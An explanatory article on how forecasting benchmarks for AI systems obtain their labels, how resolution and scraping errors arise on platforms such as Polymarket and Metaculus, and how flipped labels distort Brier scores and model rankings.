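# Resolution errors in benchmarks that score AI forecasting systems

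## How forecasting benchmarks get their answers

A forecasting benchmark measures how well an AI system assigns probabilities to events. Its builders collect questions, most of them with yes-or-no answers, and ask the system for a probability on each. They then compare each probability with a stored answer called the label, which is usually 1 for yes and 0 for no. Many labels come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities, and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the share price works as a probability. Other labels come from public datasets, or from a person or AI agent who looks up the answer. When a yes-or-no label is wrong, the forecaster who gave the true outcome a higher probability gets the worse score.

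### A question from wording to ruling

A fairly typical question is *US unemployment above 4.5% before 2029?* from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The question dates from 2025, when the US unemployment rate was 4.2%. The resolution criteria, listed below the title, are the written rules for what counts as yes, by when and according to whom. For this question, the answer is yes if the rate reaches or exceeds 4.5% at any point before 1 January 2029. The settling source, the publication used to decide the outcome, is the official monthly rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency for employment data. The question resolved YES on 21 December 2025, three years before its deadline. A question's official answer is its resolution, and the decision behind that answer is the ruling.

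At a rate of exactly 4.5%, the question resolves no under its title ("above 4.5%") but yes under its criteria ("reaches or exceeds"). The criteria normally take precedence. Polymarket, for example, warns traders that the title only describes the question and the rules define how it resolves. Someone who copied only the titles into a dataset and looked up the answers later could record the wrong answer to a question like this one.

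A question also has a closing date, after which the platform accepts no more forecasts, and this can fall long before the answer is known. The dataset that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* includes a question on whether the US Centers for Disease Control would classify a coronavirus variant as "high consequence" by 1 August 2022. It opened on 31 July 2021, closed on 1 November 2021, and resolved no on 2 August 2022, nine months after closing.

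Platforms differ in who resolves a question. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do so. On Manifold, the question's creator resolves it using their own judgment, and moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional cases. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond (typically $750) with a system called the UMA oracle. The proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours, and after two disputed proposals the holders of UMA's tokens vote. Kalshi, a US exchange, resolves its own markets. According to its *Market Outcomes*, it uses the contract's terms and data from the source agency named in the contract. A benchmark that takes questions from several platforms therefore mixes decisions by paid staff, hobbyists and token holders.

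Some questions are annulled, which means they are cancelled without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear to decide it, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. Manifold marks cancelled questions "N/A" and returns the traders' stakes, and only moderators and staff can do this.

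### Scoring a forecast against a label

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probability and label. For N questions with forecasts p and labels y,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. Take a single forecast of 0.8. If the label is 1, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the label is 0, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

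The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of yes is q and reports p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², whose derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p = q. Even an honest forecaster who says 0.8 about events that happen 80% of the time expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, rather than zero. One outcome therefore reveals very little about skill, and benchmarks need hundreds of questions to separate good forecasters from slightly better ones.

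Some leaderboards convert the Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which constant forecasts of 0.5 score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Both measures are calculated from the label, y, rather than from the event itself, so errors in the label carry over to the score.

### Three routes to a label

The simplest way to get an answer is to copy the forecasting platform's ruling. Zou, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) for Autocast, an early benchmark now mainly of historical interest. They collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, and copied the answers to those that had resolved.

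Benchmarks still commonly copy their answers from the platforms that supplied the questions. ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is still running in 2026, does this for its market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of these asks whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of the world's banana exports before 2035. The ForecastBench entry stores the criteria from Metaculus, which are about exports. In a separate field, it stores ForecastBench's own criterion: "Resolves to the outcome of the question found at", followed by a link to the Metaculus page. Strictly, then, the question is about how Metaculus will resolve it. If the Metaculus administrators misread the export figures, ForecastBench would be following its own rule in copying the mistake, and a forecaster who had been right about the exports would lose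 points.

A benchmark can also compute the answer from a data series. ForecastBench does this for its dataset questions, which a program generates from templates using regularly updated sources: ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. One question is whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given future date than on the day the forecast is due. On that date, the program compares the two numbers, and no one has to interpret anything. When the benchmark launched in 2024, its question bank held 4,375 dataset questions and 2,060 market questions. Polymarket resolves its short-term price markets in much the same way, by comparing two average prices from one data feed instead of using the UMA oracle.

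Computation can only answer questions about things somebody already measures on a schedule. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) object that such questions tend to be highly correlated or relatively trivial. They wanted questions about court cases, regulation and diplomacy. Those require the remaining method, in which a resolver, either a person or an AI system, researches the outcome and assigns the label.

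Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and had other agents answer them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, searched the web for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, for which an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. In the end, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and 5 were annulled.

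An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two labels were the opposite of the correct answer, and two questions should have had no answer. The team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval is wide because the sample is small, and the estimate applies to the models of late 2025. Automation is still appealing because careful manual work took an average of 13 minutes a question, and the full set would take about 325 hours.

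### Live benchmarks and backtests

Benchmarks also differ in when the answers become known. A live benchmark asks about future events and waits for the outcomes. A backtest uses questions whose outcomes the builder already knows, and asks the system to forecast as if from an earlier date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX as live benchmarks. *FutureWorld* (Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another, with up to 50 new questions a day. Current backtests include BTF-2, Agentic Time Machine and Wang and colleagues' own FABench, whose 287 questions all use 1 July 2026 as the forecast date.

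Outcomes cannot leak in a live benchmark because the events haven't happened yet, but a developer may wait months for a score. Backtests give scores immediately, but those scores are valid only if the builder keeps later information out of the system's search results and training data.

The operator of a live benchmark has to keep checking for answers. Han and colleagues write questions whose answers should appear the next day, but they collect the outcomes after two days because more of the questions have answers by then. ForecastBench's dataset questions run from one week to ten years ahead, and its program checks for new outcomes every night. The builder of a backtest can look at all the answers before publishing and drop any question that lacks one, as Wang and colleagues did. After publication, a backtest's labels change only if somebody revises the dataset, even if the platform or agency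 that supplied them later corrects its answer.

Some benchmarks are hard to classify as live or backtest. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai et al., 2026) lists Daily Oracle as live because it keeps generating questions from the daily news. Wang and colleagues class it as a backtest because the article behind each question already reports the outcome. Their classification is more useful for thinking about labels, since the answer exists before the question does. Bosse and colleagues used a method that falls between the two. Their agents gathered evidence in October 2025, before the outcomes, but Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, made its forecasts from that saved research, with a prompt that gave the earlier date as the current one.

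### From event to label

Several steps separate an event from the number in a benchmark, and an error can enter at any of them. The table shows these steps for the unemployment question and the Abbeville temperature question.

| Step | Unemployment (Manifold) | Temperature (ForecastBench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Unemployment reaches 4.5% or more | One day in Abbeville is warmer than another |
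| Published record | BLS publishes the monthly rate | Météo-France's daily averages appear on DBnomics |
| Ruling | The creator or a moderator resolves the question YES | None; a program compares two values |
| Stored field | Manifold's database holds YES | The field "resolved_to" holds the result |
| Benchmark label | 1, in any benchmark that copies the ruling | 1 if the later day was warmer, otherwise 0 |

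The last step often involves more than copying the answer. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues store a number in "resolved_to" and a true-or-false value in "resolved" for each answer. Both fields are necessary because the benchmark also scores market questions that are still open, using the previous day's crowd forecast in place of the answer. A researcher who read only the number could mistake a crowd forecast for an outcome.

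Builders also change labels on purpose. To balance true and false answers in Autocast, Zou and colleagues had a language model rewrite some questions in the negative, reversed the labels to match, and checked the rewording by hand. Half of ForecastBench's original question set consisted of pairs of questions, and forecasters had to give a probability for every combination of answers, such as "not the first event, but the second". To work out the label for that combination, the program has to reverse the first answer. In either benchmark, a mistake in the negation makes the label wrong even if the platform ruled correctly.

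A label can be wrong or missing. Of the hundred questions that Bosse and colleagues checked, two had reversed answers. Three others had no answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the sources that the criteria allowed did not publish the figure needed.

The correct answer to a question can change after it resolves, because agencies revise their numbers. Two questions on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, both about data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), handle revisions differently. *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025) has a threshold of 4.8% and counts the first revision, so a month that BLS first put at 4.6% and then raised to 4.9% would qualify. *For which month will the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) next report* (2025), which is about job openings, uses the figures as first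 reported. A benchmark builder who fetches the current figure from a database may get one that has been revised more than once, which fits neither rule.

Finally, the answer can depend on which source is used. One Kalshi contract on whether a golfer makes the cut at a tournament ranks the acceptable sources, starting with the tournament's governing body, then ESPN and Fox Sports, so traders know in advance which one counts if two disagree. If the criteria don't rank the sources, the label may depend on which one the resolver happens to check.

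## How wrong labels get into a dataset

An error can enter before anyone rules on a question, because platforms take their answers from published records, which can lag behind events. In spring 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve had stood at 415.44 million for several weeks, but on 11 March the Department of Energy announced an emergency release of 172 million. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trading agent built on Google's Gemini 3 worked out the next official figure. The government's weekly report counts the stock as of 7 a.m. on Friday, and the department had awarded the first release contracts only on Friday 27 March. The agent bought yes shares at 12 cents. The report gave 415.44 million barrels, and the shares rose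 to 87 cents. Some oil may already have left by 1 April, so a yes label could match the report even if the reserve no longer held more than 415 million barrels that day.

### Contested rulings

In 2025, people traded more than $200 million on a Polymarket market called *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* The answer would be yes if Ukraine's president appeared in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it wasn't a matching set or had no tie. People proposed and disputed both answers, which sent the question to a vote of UMA's token holders, who chose no. Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the interpretation was subjective. UMA's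 co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation.

Concentrated voting power is a flaw in the procedure, but it doesn't make the answer wrong. The vagueness of "suit" is a harder problem, because honest voters could disagree about the same photograph.

The April 2026 version of Kalshi's contract *What will be the top AI model this month?* resolved yes if Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6-thinking was the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April, but the rule didn't specify which ranking to use. Gu and colleagues note that leaderboards such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis can disagree on a given day, so the answer depended on which one Kalshi picked. They contacted Kalshi about contracts of this kind, and later monthly versions specify LMArena. The researchers, one of whom works at Kalshi Research, expect such gaps to disappear as the platforms mature.

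They dropped this contract from a live trial in which their agent traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. They also excluded two whole groups of contracts:

- contracts on whether somebody will mention a particular thing in public, because language models had forecast these much worse in earlier tests;
- contracts whose listed closing time fell more than an hour after the event had really resolved.

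Gu and colleagues excluded the "mentions" contracts because the models were weak on them, not because the answers were in doubt. Copying this exclusion would make a benchmark easier without making its labels more accurate. They applied all these conditions only to the live trial, not to their main comparison of 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on archived Kalshi and Polymarket events.

Clearer wording might not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation. That is plausible, but they tested only whether models from 2025 and earlier could predict disputes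 from the rules. A newer model or a careful human might do better.

### Rules and answers that change

Platforms sometimes change a question's rules while it is open. Polymarket may add a note called "Additional context" after trading has begun if something unforeseen happens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, used public blockchain records to reconstruct the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to late 2025. Question creators had posted 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 of the questions (0.7%). About 83% of the clarification records fell between the request for an answer and the first proposed answer. Polymarket's newer contracts create that request when they set up the question.

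A dataset builder may copy a question's rules on the first day and its answer on the last. If the rules were clarified in between, the label will follow the clarified rules, but the AI system will see only the original ones. If the clarification settled a borderline case, the system may lose points for correctly applying the rules it was given. The builder can avoid this by storing each clarification with its date. The clarification's author also matters, because anyone can attach an update to a question's blockchain record. Of the 1,570 updates that Nechepurenko found, 12 came from someone other than the question's creator.

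A dataset can also end up with a wrong label if it copies an answer that later changes, as when a Manifold moderator overturns a ruling. On Polymarket, the main danger is copying a proposed answer before it becomes final. Nechepurenko compared first proposals with the final settled values for one version of Polymarket's contracts. They matched in 99.76% of cases in September 2025, 99.83% in October and 99.90% in November, with about 85 mismatches in 54,845 cases in total.

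The share is small, but a dataset that copied first proposals would be wrong mainly on contested questions, since undisputed proposals normally stand. The simplest remedy is to wait for settlement, which typically takes UMA another three to four days when people also dispute the replacement proposal. After settlement, nobody can change the answer through the ordinary process. Nechepurenko found 51 records of clarifications posted after settlement, but no evidence that any of them changed an outcome.

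### Mistakes in copying

A scraper, the program that collects questions for a dataset, can get the label wrong even when everyone agrees on the answer. Most scrapers request data through a platform's API, and they can fail when the platform moves or renames a field. Metaculus did both when it rebuilt its site as open-source software. The staff member christian explained in *Updates to Metaculus API* that the "resolution" field would move inside another field called "question", and that a separate true-or-false field, "resolved", would show whether there was an answer. The status "RESOLVED" changed to lower case.

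An old scraper that looked for "resolution" in its former place would find nothing. Whoever maintained it would notice a crash, but if the scraper filled blanks with 0, it would label every question in the new batch "no", and the dataset would look normal apart from its lack of yes answers.

Some questions resolve to neither yes nor no. A Polymarket question can pay out 0, 0.5 or 1 per yes share, and question creators on Manifold can resolve a question to a percentage. If a scraper is written to handle only 0 and 1, a single line of code may determine how it labels a 0.5. In Python, `round(0.5)` gives 0, which is a no, while `bool(0.5)` gives True, which is a yes, and neither matches the ruling. The dataset's builder could reasonably drop the question or keep the 0.5, but has to choose before writing the code that converts resolutions to labels.

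A program can also swap yes and no when its sources list them in different orders. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 3.29 million Polymarket market records from several sources. One record covers the 2024 market on whether Donald Trump would win the US presidency. The text sent to the oracle lists no first and yes second. The payout record lists yes first, so [1, 0] means that the yes shares paid out. The table of trades uses a third scheme, with 1 for yes and 2 for no. A program that read the payout in the oracle's order would label Trump's victory a no, and would reverse the label of every other market with the same layout.

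Questions with several possible answers can also produce wrong labels, because Polymarket usually splits them into linked yes-or-no contracts, one for each candidate or team, and allows only one to resolve yes. The organisers of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket could mark only one of them as the winner. A dataset that turned each contract into its own question would label one of the winners "no", even if the scraper copied Polymarket's ruling correctly.

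The scraper also has to attach each ruling to the right question. Titles are unreliable for this because Kalshi reused *What will be the top AI model this month?* month after month. Nechepurenko matched blockchain records to Polymarket's question data only when their identifiers agreed exactly, which left 44% of the questions unmatched. Jia and colleagues use titles and deadlines when identifiers are missing, which covers more markets but risks some wrong matches. They also removed 507,457 placeholder rows, nearly all of them for markets listed elsewhere in the data.

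Dates can cause problems even when the label is right. Kalshi's "close_time" is the trading deadline, which is sometimes hours or days after the public has learned the outcome. If a benchmark accepted forecasts until then, some systems could look up the outcome instead of predicting it. Gu and colleagues point to another Kalshi field, "expected_expiration_time", which gives when the event should resolve, as a way to spot the mismatch in advance. The gap can be much longer on Polymarket. Its market on whether Donald Trump and María Corina Machado would share the Nobel Peace Prize had an end date of 31 December 2026, but closed with a yes on 16 January. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates each Polymarket event by the first web report that meets the market's rule, instead of using the platform's dates.

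A listed date can also be too early. Polymarket's end date for the Trump market was noon UTC on 5 November 2024, before the polls had closed, and UMA settled the market more than a day later. A builder who checked on the end date and counted any market without a yes as a no would have labeled this one no, although Trump won.

### Two standards of correctness

Whether some of these labels count as errors depends on what forecasters are supposed to predict. Under the ruling standard, a label is correct if it matches the platform's final ruling. ForecastBench uses this standard for its market questions.

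The main argument for using the market's ruling as the label is fairness. Traders make or lose money according to it, so a sensible trader allows for the chance of a strange ruling. If a benchmark compares an AI system with the market price, the system should be predicting the ruling too. The standard is also easy to apply, and two people who copy the same ruling will get the same label.

Traders can follow the arguments on Polymarket's Discord server and learn how UMA's voters tend to interpret a word like "suit", but an AI system may see only the question's title and criteria. Its score will then partly measure how well it knows the platform, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether an event will happen.

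Under the criteria standard, a label is correct if it is the answer you get by applying a plain reading of the resolution criteria to the facts. This is closer to what most people mean by a correct forecast, and it lets benchmark developers overrule a platform's resolution. However, someone has to judge each case again, and their reading has no special authority. For the suit market, a second judge would only add another opinion. From here on, "mislabel" means a label that fails the criteria standard.

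| Case | Ruling standard | Criteria standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil reserve labelled from a report that lags behind events | Correct | Correct, because the report is the settling source |
| Zelensky's suit, ruled no | Correct | Open to dispute |
| "Top AI model", with no ranking named | Correct, whichever ranking Kalshi used | No definite answer |
| Rules clarified after the builder copied them | Correct | Correct for the new text, possibly wrong for the copied one |
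| Joint chess champion labelled no | Correct | Error, unless the rules covered a shared title |
| Copied ruling that the platform later reversed | Error | Depends on which ruling followed the criteria |
| 50-50 ruling stored as no | Error | Error, unless the criteria called for no |
| True yes stored as no after an API change | Error | Error |

The standards differ mostly in how they treat a platform's rulings. A benchmark builder who finds a copying mistake can usually correct it without choosing a standard, because the stored answer matches neither the platform's decision nor the question's criteria. But a builder who corrects a platform's ruling rejects the standard that treats the ruling as the right answer, at least for that question.

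### Disputes, reversals and errors

A dispute means only that somebody challenged a proposed answer, so the share of disputed questions is not an error rate. The challenge may fail, or it may succeed because the answer was proposed too early, even if that answer later turns out to be right. A reversal means that one answer replaced another, and either could be wrong. A label can also be wrong without any dispute or reversal, if nobody noticed the mistake.

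Several teams have counted disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals to UMA are disputed. UMA also serves customers other than Polymarket, and the rates for Polymarket alone are lower.

| Source | What they counted | Disputed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nechepurenko | 159,447 proposals, to late 2025 | 1,604 | 1.0% |
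| Wen and colleagues | 140,582 events, to October 2025 | 558 | 0.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 2,123,464 proposals, to September 2026 | 4,334 | 0.2% |

The last row has 13 times as many proposals as the first but less than three times as many disputes. The share of proposals that are disputed seems to have fallen as Polymarket grew, although the datasets don't cover exactly the same contracts. Most disputes also end quickly. Only 253 of the 1,604 that Nechepurenko counted were against a replacement proposal, which is the kind of dispute that UMA's token holders normally vote on.

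Jia and colleagues call any disputed market a "wrong-case" market, so a list of mislabels taken from that category would include many sound rulings and omit every error that went unchallenged. The same unchallenged error could reach many labels if whoever controlled a busy blockchain address misread a common type of question when proposing outcomes. For one version of Polymarket's contracts, Nechepurenko found that the busiest address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and that the busiest address in November, possibly a different one, made 45%.

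One way to look for errors among disputed rulings is to compare them with a second judgment. Wen and colleagues asked five language models with web search to decide 259 disputed markets that had since resolved, using only information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 markets (89.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228, and GPT-4o on 203.

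The 27 markets on which DeepSeek disagreed would be a good place to start looking for wrong rulings, though the model could be wrong instead. Agreement is also weak evidence that a ruling was right, because some models may have seen the result despite instructions to ignore later information. The sample contains only disputed markets, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other 99% or so.

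None of these figures is a mislabel rate for Polymarket. They can't stand in for one on Metaculus, Manifold or Kalshi either, where staff or question creators make the rulings. Measuring the rate on any platform would mean drawing a random sample of resolved questions, including the uncontroversial ones, and checking each against its criteria. If the true rate were 1%, an estimate accurate to within half a percentage point (at 95% confidence) would need a sample of

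n ≈ 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 questions.

At the 13 minutes a question that careful manual work took Bosse and colleagues, that is about 330 hours for each platform.

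## What wrong labels do to accuracy scores

We can calculate how any given rate of wrong labels would affect a benchmark's scores, even if nobody knows the actual rate. For the Brier score, this takes a few lines of algebra. Random errors worsen the scores of confident forecasters more than those of cautious ones, though rarely by enough to change their ranking.

### The cost of one flip

Suppose an event happens after a forecaster gave it probability p. The squared error should be (1 − p)². If the benchmark records a no, the squared error is p² instead, a change of

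p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1.

If an event happens but the benchmark records a no, the Brier score of a forecast with probability p changes by 2p − 1. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.8 worse than it should, and a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.6 better. A forecast of 0.5 scores the same because it is equally far from both answers. If the event doesn't happen and the benchmark records a yes, the change is 1 − 2p.

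When two forecasters answer the same question, a flipped label changes the gap between their squared errors by twice the difference between their probabilities. If one said 0.9 and the other 0.8, the gap changes by 0.2. If both said 0.9, their errors change by the same amount, so the flip can't affect which of them ranks higher.

### Random flips and sharpness

Now suppose each label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, whatever the true answer and whatever anyone forecast. A forecast with true squared error b keeps that error with probability 1 − e, and otherwise gets the error for the opposite answer. The errors for the two answers always add up to p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½[1 + (2p − 1)²]. The expected squared error is therefore

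(1 − e)b + e{½[1 + (2p − 1)²] − b} = (1 − 2e)b + (e/2)[1 + (2p − 1)²].

Averaging over all the questions gives

expected observed Brier score = (1 − 2e)B + (e/2)(1 + S),

where B is the true Brier score and S is sharpness, the mean of (2p − 1)². Sharpness is 0 for someone who always answers 0.5 and 1 for someone who only ever answers 0 or 1.

Two simple cases confirm the formula. A perfect forecaster has B = 0 and S = 1, so the expected score is e. If 2% of labels are reversed, the forecaster gets a squared error of 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.02. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has B = 0.25 and S = 0, so the expected score is 0.25 for any e.

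*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes this kind of noise as replacing some labels with random draws from the possible answers, rather than reversing them. For yes-or-no questions, reversing 2% of the labels is equivalent to deciding 4% of them by coin toss, because half the tosses give the correct label. On the questions decided by coin toss, a forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25, while one who says 0 or 1 scores 0.5 on average. The sharpness term in the formula is this extra penalty for confident forecasts.

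*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives the general version, for any number of answers and any measure of error. The paper is about training image and text classifiers on unreliable labels, but the algebra is the same. If a forecast's errors against all the possible answers add up to the same total for every forecast, moderate random noise moves every score towards the same value and can't change the expected ranking. The absolute error |p − y| has this property because p and 1 − p always add up to 1. The squared error doesn't, because its total depends on how close p is to 0 or 1.

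Switching to the absolute error would be a bad trade, though. Somebody who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an absolute error of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so they do best by claiming certainty. Every measure with this immunity has the same defect. If the errors for yes and no are L₁ and L₀, and L₁ + L₀ = C, a forecaster who believes q expects

qL₁ + (1 − q)(C − L₁) = (1 − q)C + (2q − 1)L₁.

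If a score is immune to random label flips, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability q above 0.5 minimizes expected loss by minimizing L₁, the loss if the event happens. Forecasters who believe 0.6 and 0.99 should therefore give the same answer, so such a score cannot also reward honest probabilities.

Measures based only on the order of the forecasts are safer to use when some labels are wrong. The usual one is AUC-ROC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random event that didn't. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of label noise, the best ordering according to the noisy labels is also the best according to the correct ones. When label errors are unrelated to the forecasts, they pull everyone's AUC-ROC towards 0.5 by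 the same proportion. But halving every probability leaves the AUC-ROC unchanged, so it can't replace the Brier score.

### When the worse forecaster leads

The sharpness penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster, Ann, always puts 97.4% on the answer she favours and is right 89.5% of the time, while another, Ben, always puts 81.6% on his and is right 88.9% of the time. Ann is overconfident and Ben is underconfident, but Ann has the slightly better Brier score when every label is correct. If 2% of the labels are reversed at random, Ben has the better score.

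| | True Brier score | Sharpness | Expected score with 2% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.96 × 0.100 + 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.115 |
| Ben | 0.104 | 0.4 | 0.96 × 0.104 + 0.01 × 1.4 = 0.114 |

Such reversals are uncommon because random flips can overturn a true lead only if the lead is smaller than e / [2(1 − 2e)] times the difference in sharpness. The next table gives the largest lead that random flips can overturn.

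| Flip rate | Sharpness differs by 0.1 | Sharpness differs by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 2% | 0.0010 | 0.0052 |
| 5% | 0.0028 | 0.0139 |
| 10% | 0.0063 | 0.0313 |

Ann's lead of 0.004 is vulnerable at a 2% flip rate only because her sharpness is so far from Ben's.

Wrong labels can't reverse the ranking of two well-calibrated forecasters, except by chance. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score B is the mean of p(1 − p), which equals (1 − S)/4, so the sharper of two such forecasters has the better expected score. Substituting S = 1 − 4B into the flip formula gives (1 − 4e)B + e. When 2% of labels are wrong, this is 0.92B + 0.02, which shrinks the gap between the two forecasters by 8% and keeps their order.

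Readers can also use the formula to check whether wrong labels could explain a published gap between two forecasters. If the two are equally accurate and 2% of the labels are flipped, the observed gap is 0.01 times the difference in their sharpness. Wrong labels alone would therefore produce a gap of 0.006 only if the forecasters' sharpness differed by 0.6.

Three recent experiments show a range of actual score gaps. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast, each rewarded with a different scoring rule, and tested them on 965 questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Bosse and colleagues compared several models on questions the team generated, and also tried breaking questions into subquestions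 before forecasting. The 2% label flip rate below is an illustration, not an estimate for these datasets.

| Comparison | Observed Brier gap | Sharpness difference needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues: Brier-trained against log-trained model | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Li and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 against 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Li and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.1 against 4.6 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
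| Bosse and colleagues: with and without subquestions | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Bosse and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5 | 0.015 | 1.5 (impossible) |

Label noise could easily produce the first gap, because the two models would only need to differ in sharpness by 0.05, which would be unremarkable. Turtel and colleagues put little weight on this gap anyway, because small differences like it changed when they repeated the training with other random seeds. Li and colleagues are optimistic in treating Polymarket's settlements as error-free, but random flips at this rate wouldn't explain why the newer Opus did worse. For that, the newer model would have to give almost nothing but 0s and 1s while the older one stayed near 0.5.

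All of this assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong label. Menon and colleagues also consider noise that is highest where the outcome is most uncertain, which they think is reasonable for human labelling because people make more mistakes on hard cases. Contested rulings may follow this pattern. If traders were already unsure how Polymarket would rule on Zelensky's suit, most forecasts were near 0.5, and a wrong ruling would change their scores little. Scraping errors can also affect questions that everyone considered settled, where the same number of wrong labels will distort scores more.

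### When missed yes events outnumber false ones

Labeling errors often go in one direction. A scraper that fills blanks with 0, or a benchmark builder who checks a market too early, mislabels some yes outcomes as no but never the reverse.

Suppose 30% of events happen and a benchmark wrongly labels a tenth of those as not having happened, so 3% of its labels are wrong. An even-handed forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to every event that happens and 0.2 to every event that doesn't. A second forecaster leans towards no, giving 0.6 to events that happen and 0.05 to those that don't.

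| Errors, as 3% of all labels | Even-handed forecaster | Forecaster who leans no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Random flips | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| Missed yes events only | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| False yes labels only | 0.058 | 0.077 |

The second forecaster is truly worse by 0.010, and flipping 3% of labels at random widens the gap. But if 3% of labels are wrong and all the errors are yes events recorded as no, the second forecaster comes out ahead, because each error worsens their score by 0.2 and the other forecaster's by 0.6.

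A resolver's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes more often. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) therefore describes an AI judge by how often it accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

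Forecasting has the same problem. Most of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved no, so a resolver that always said no would usually be right but would miss every event that happened. Their human checker found two reversed labels, one in each direction. Because more than twice as many questions resolved no as yes, this would mean a higher error rate for yes questions than for no questions, but two errors are far too few to establish either rate.

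### Apparent overconfidence

Wrong labels also make calibrated forecasters look overconfident. If events in some group truly happen with frequency q, random flips make them appear to happen with frequency

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e.

If each label has a 2% chance of being flipped, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 99% chance will appear to happen 97.0% of the time. Among a hundred such events, about three will be recorded as failures on average, instead of one.

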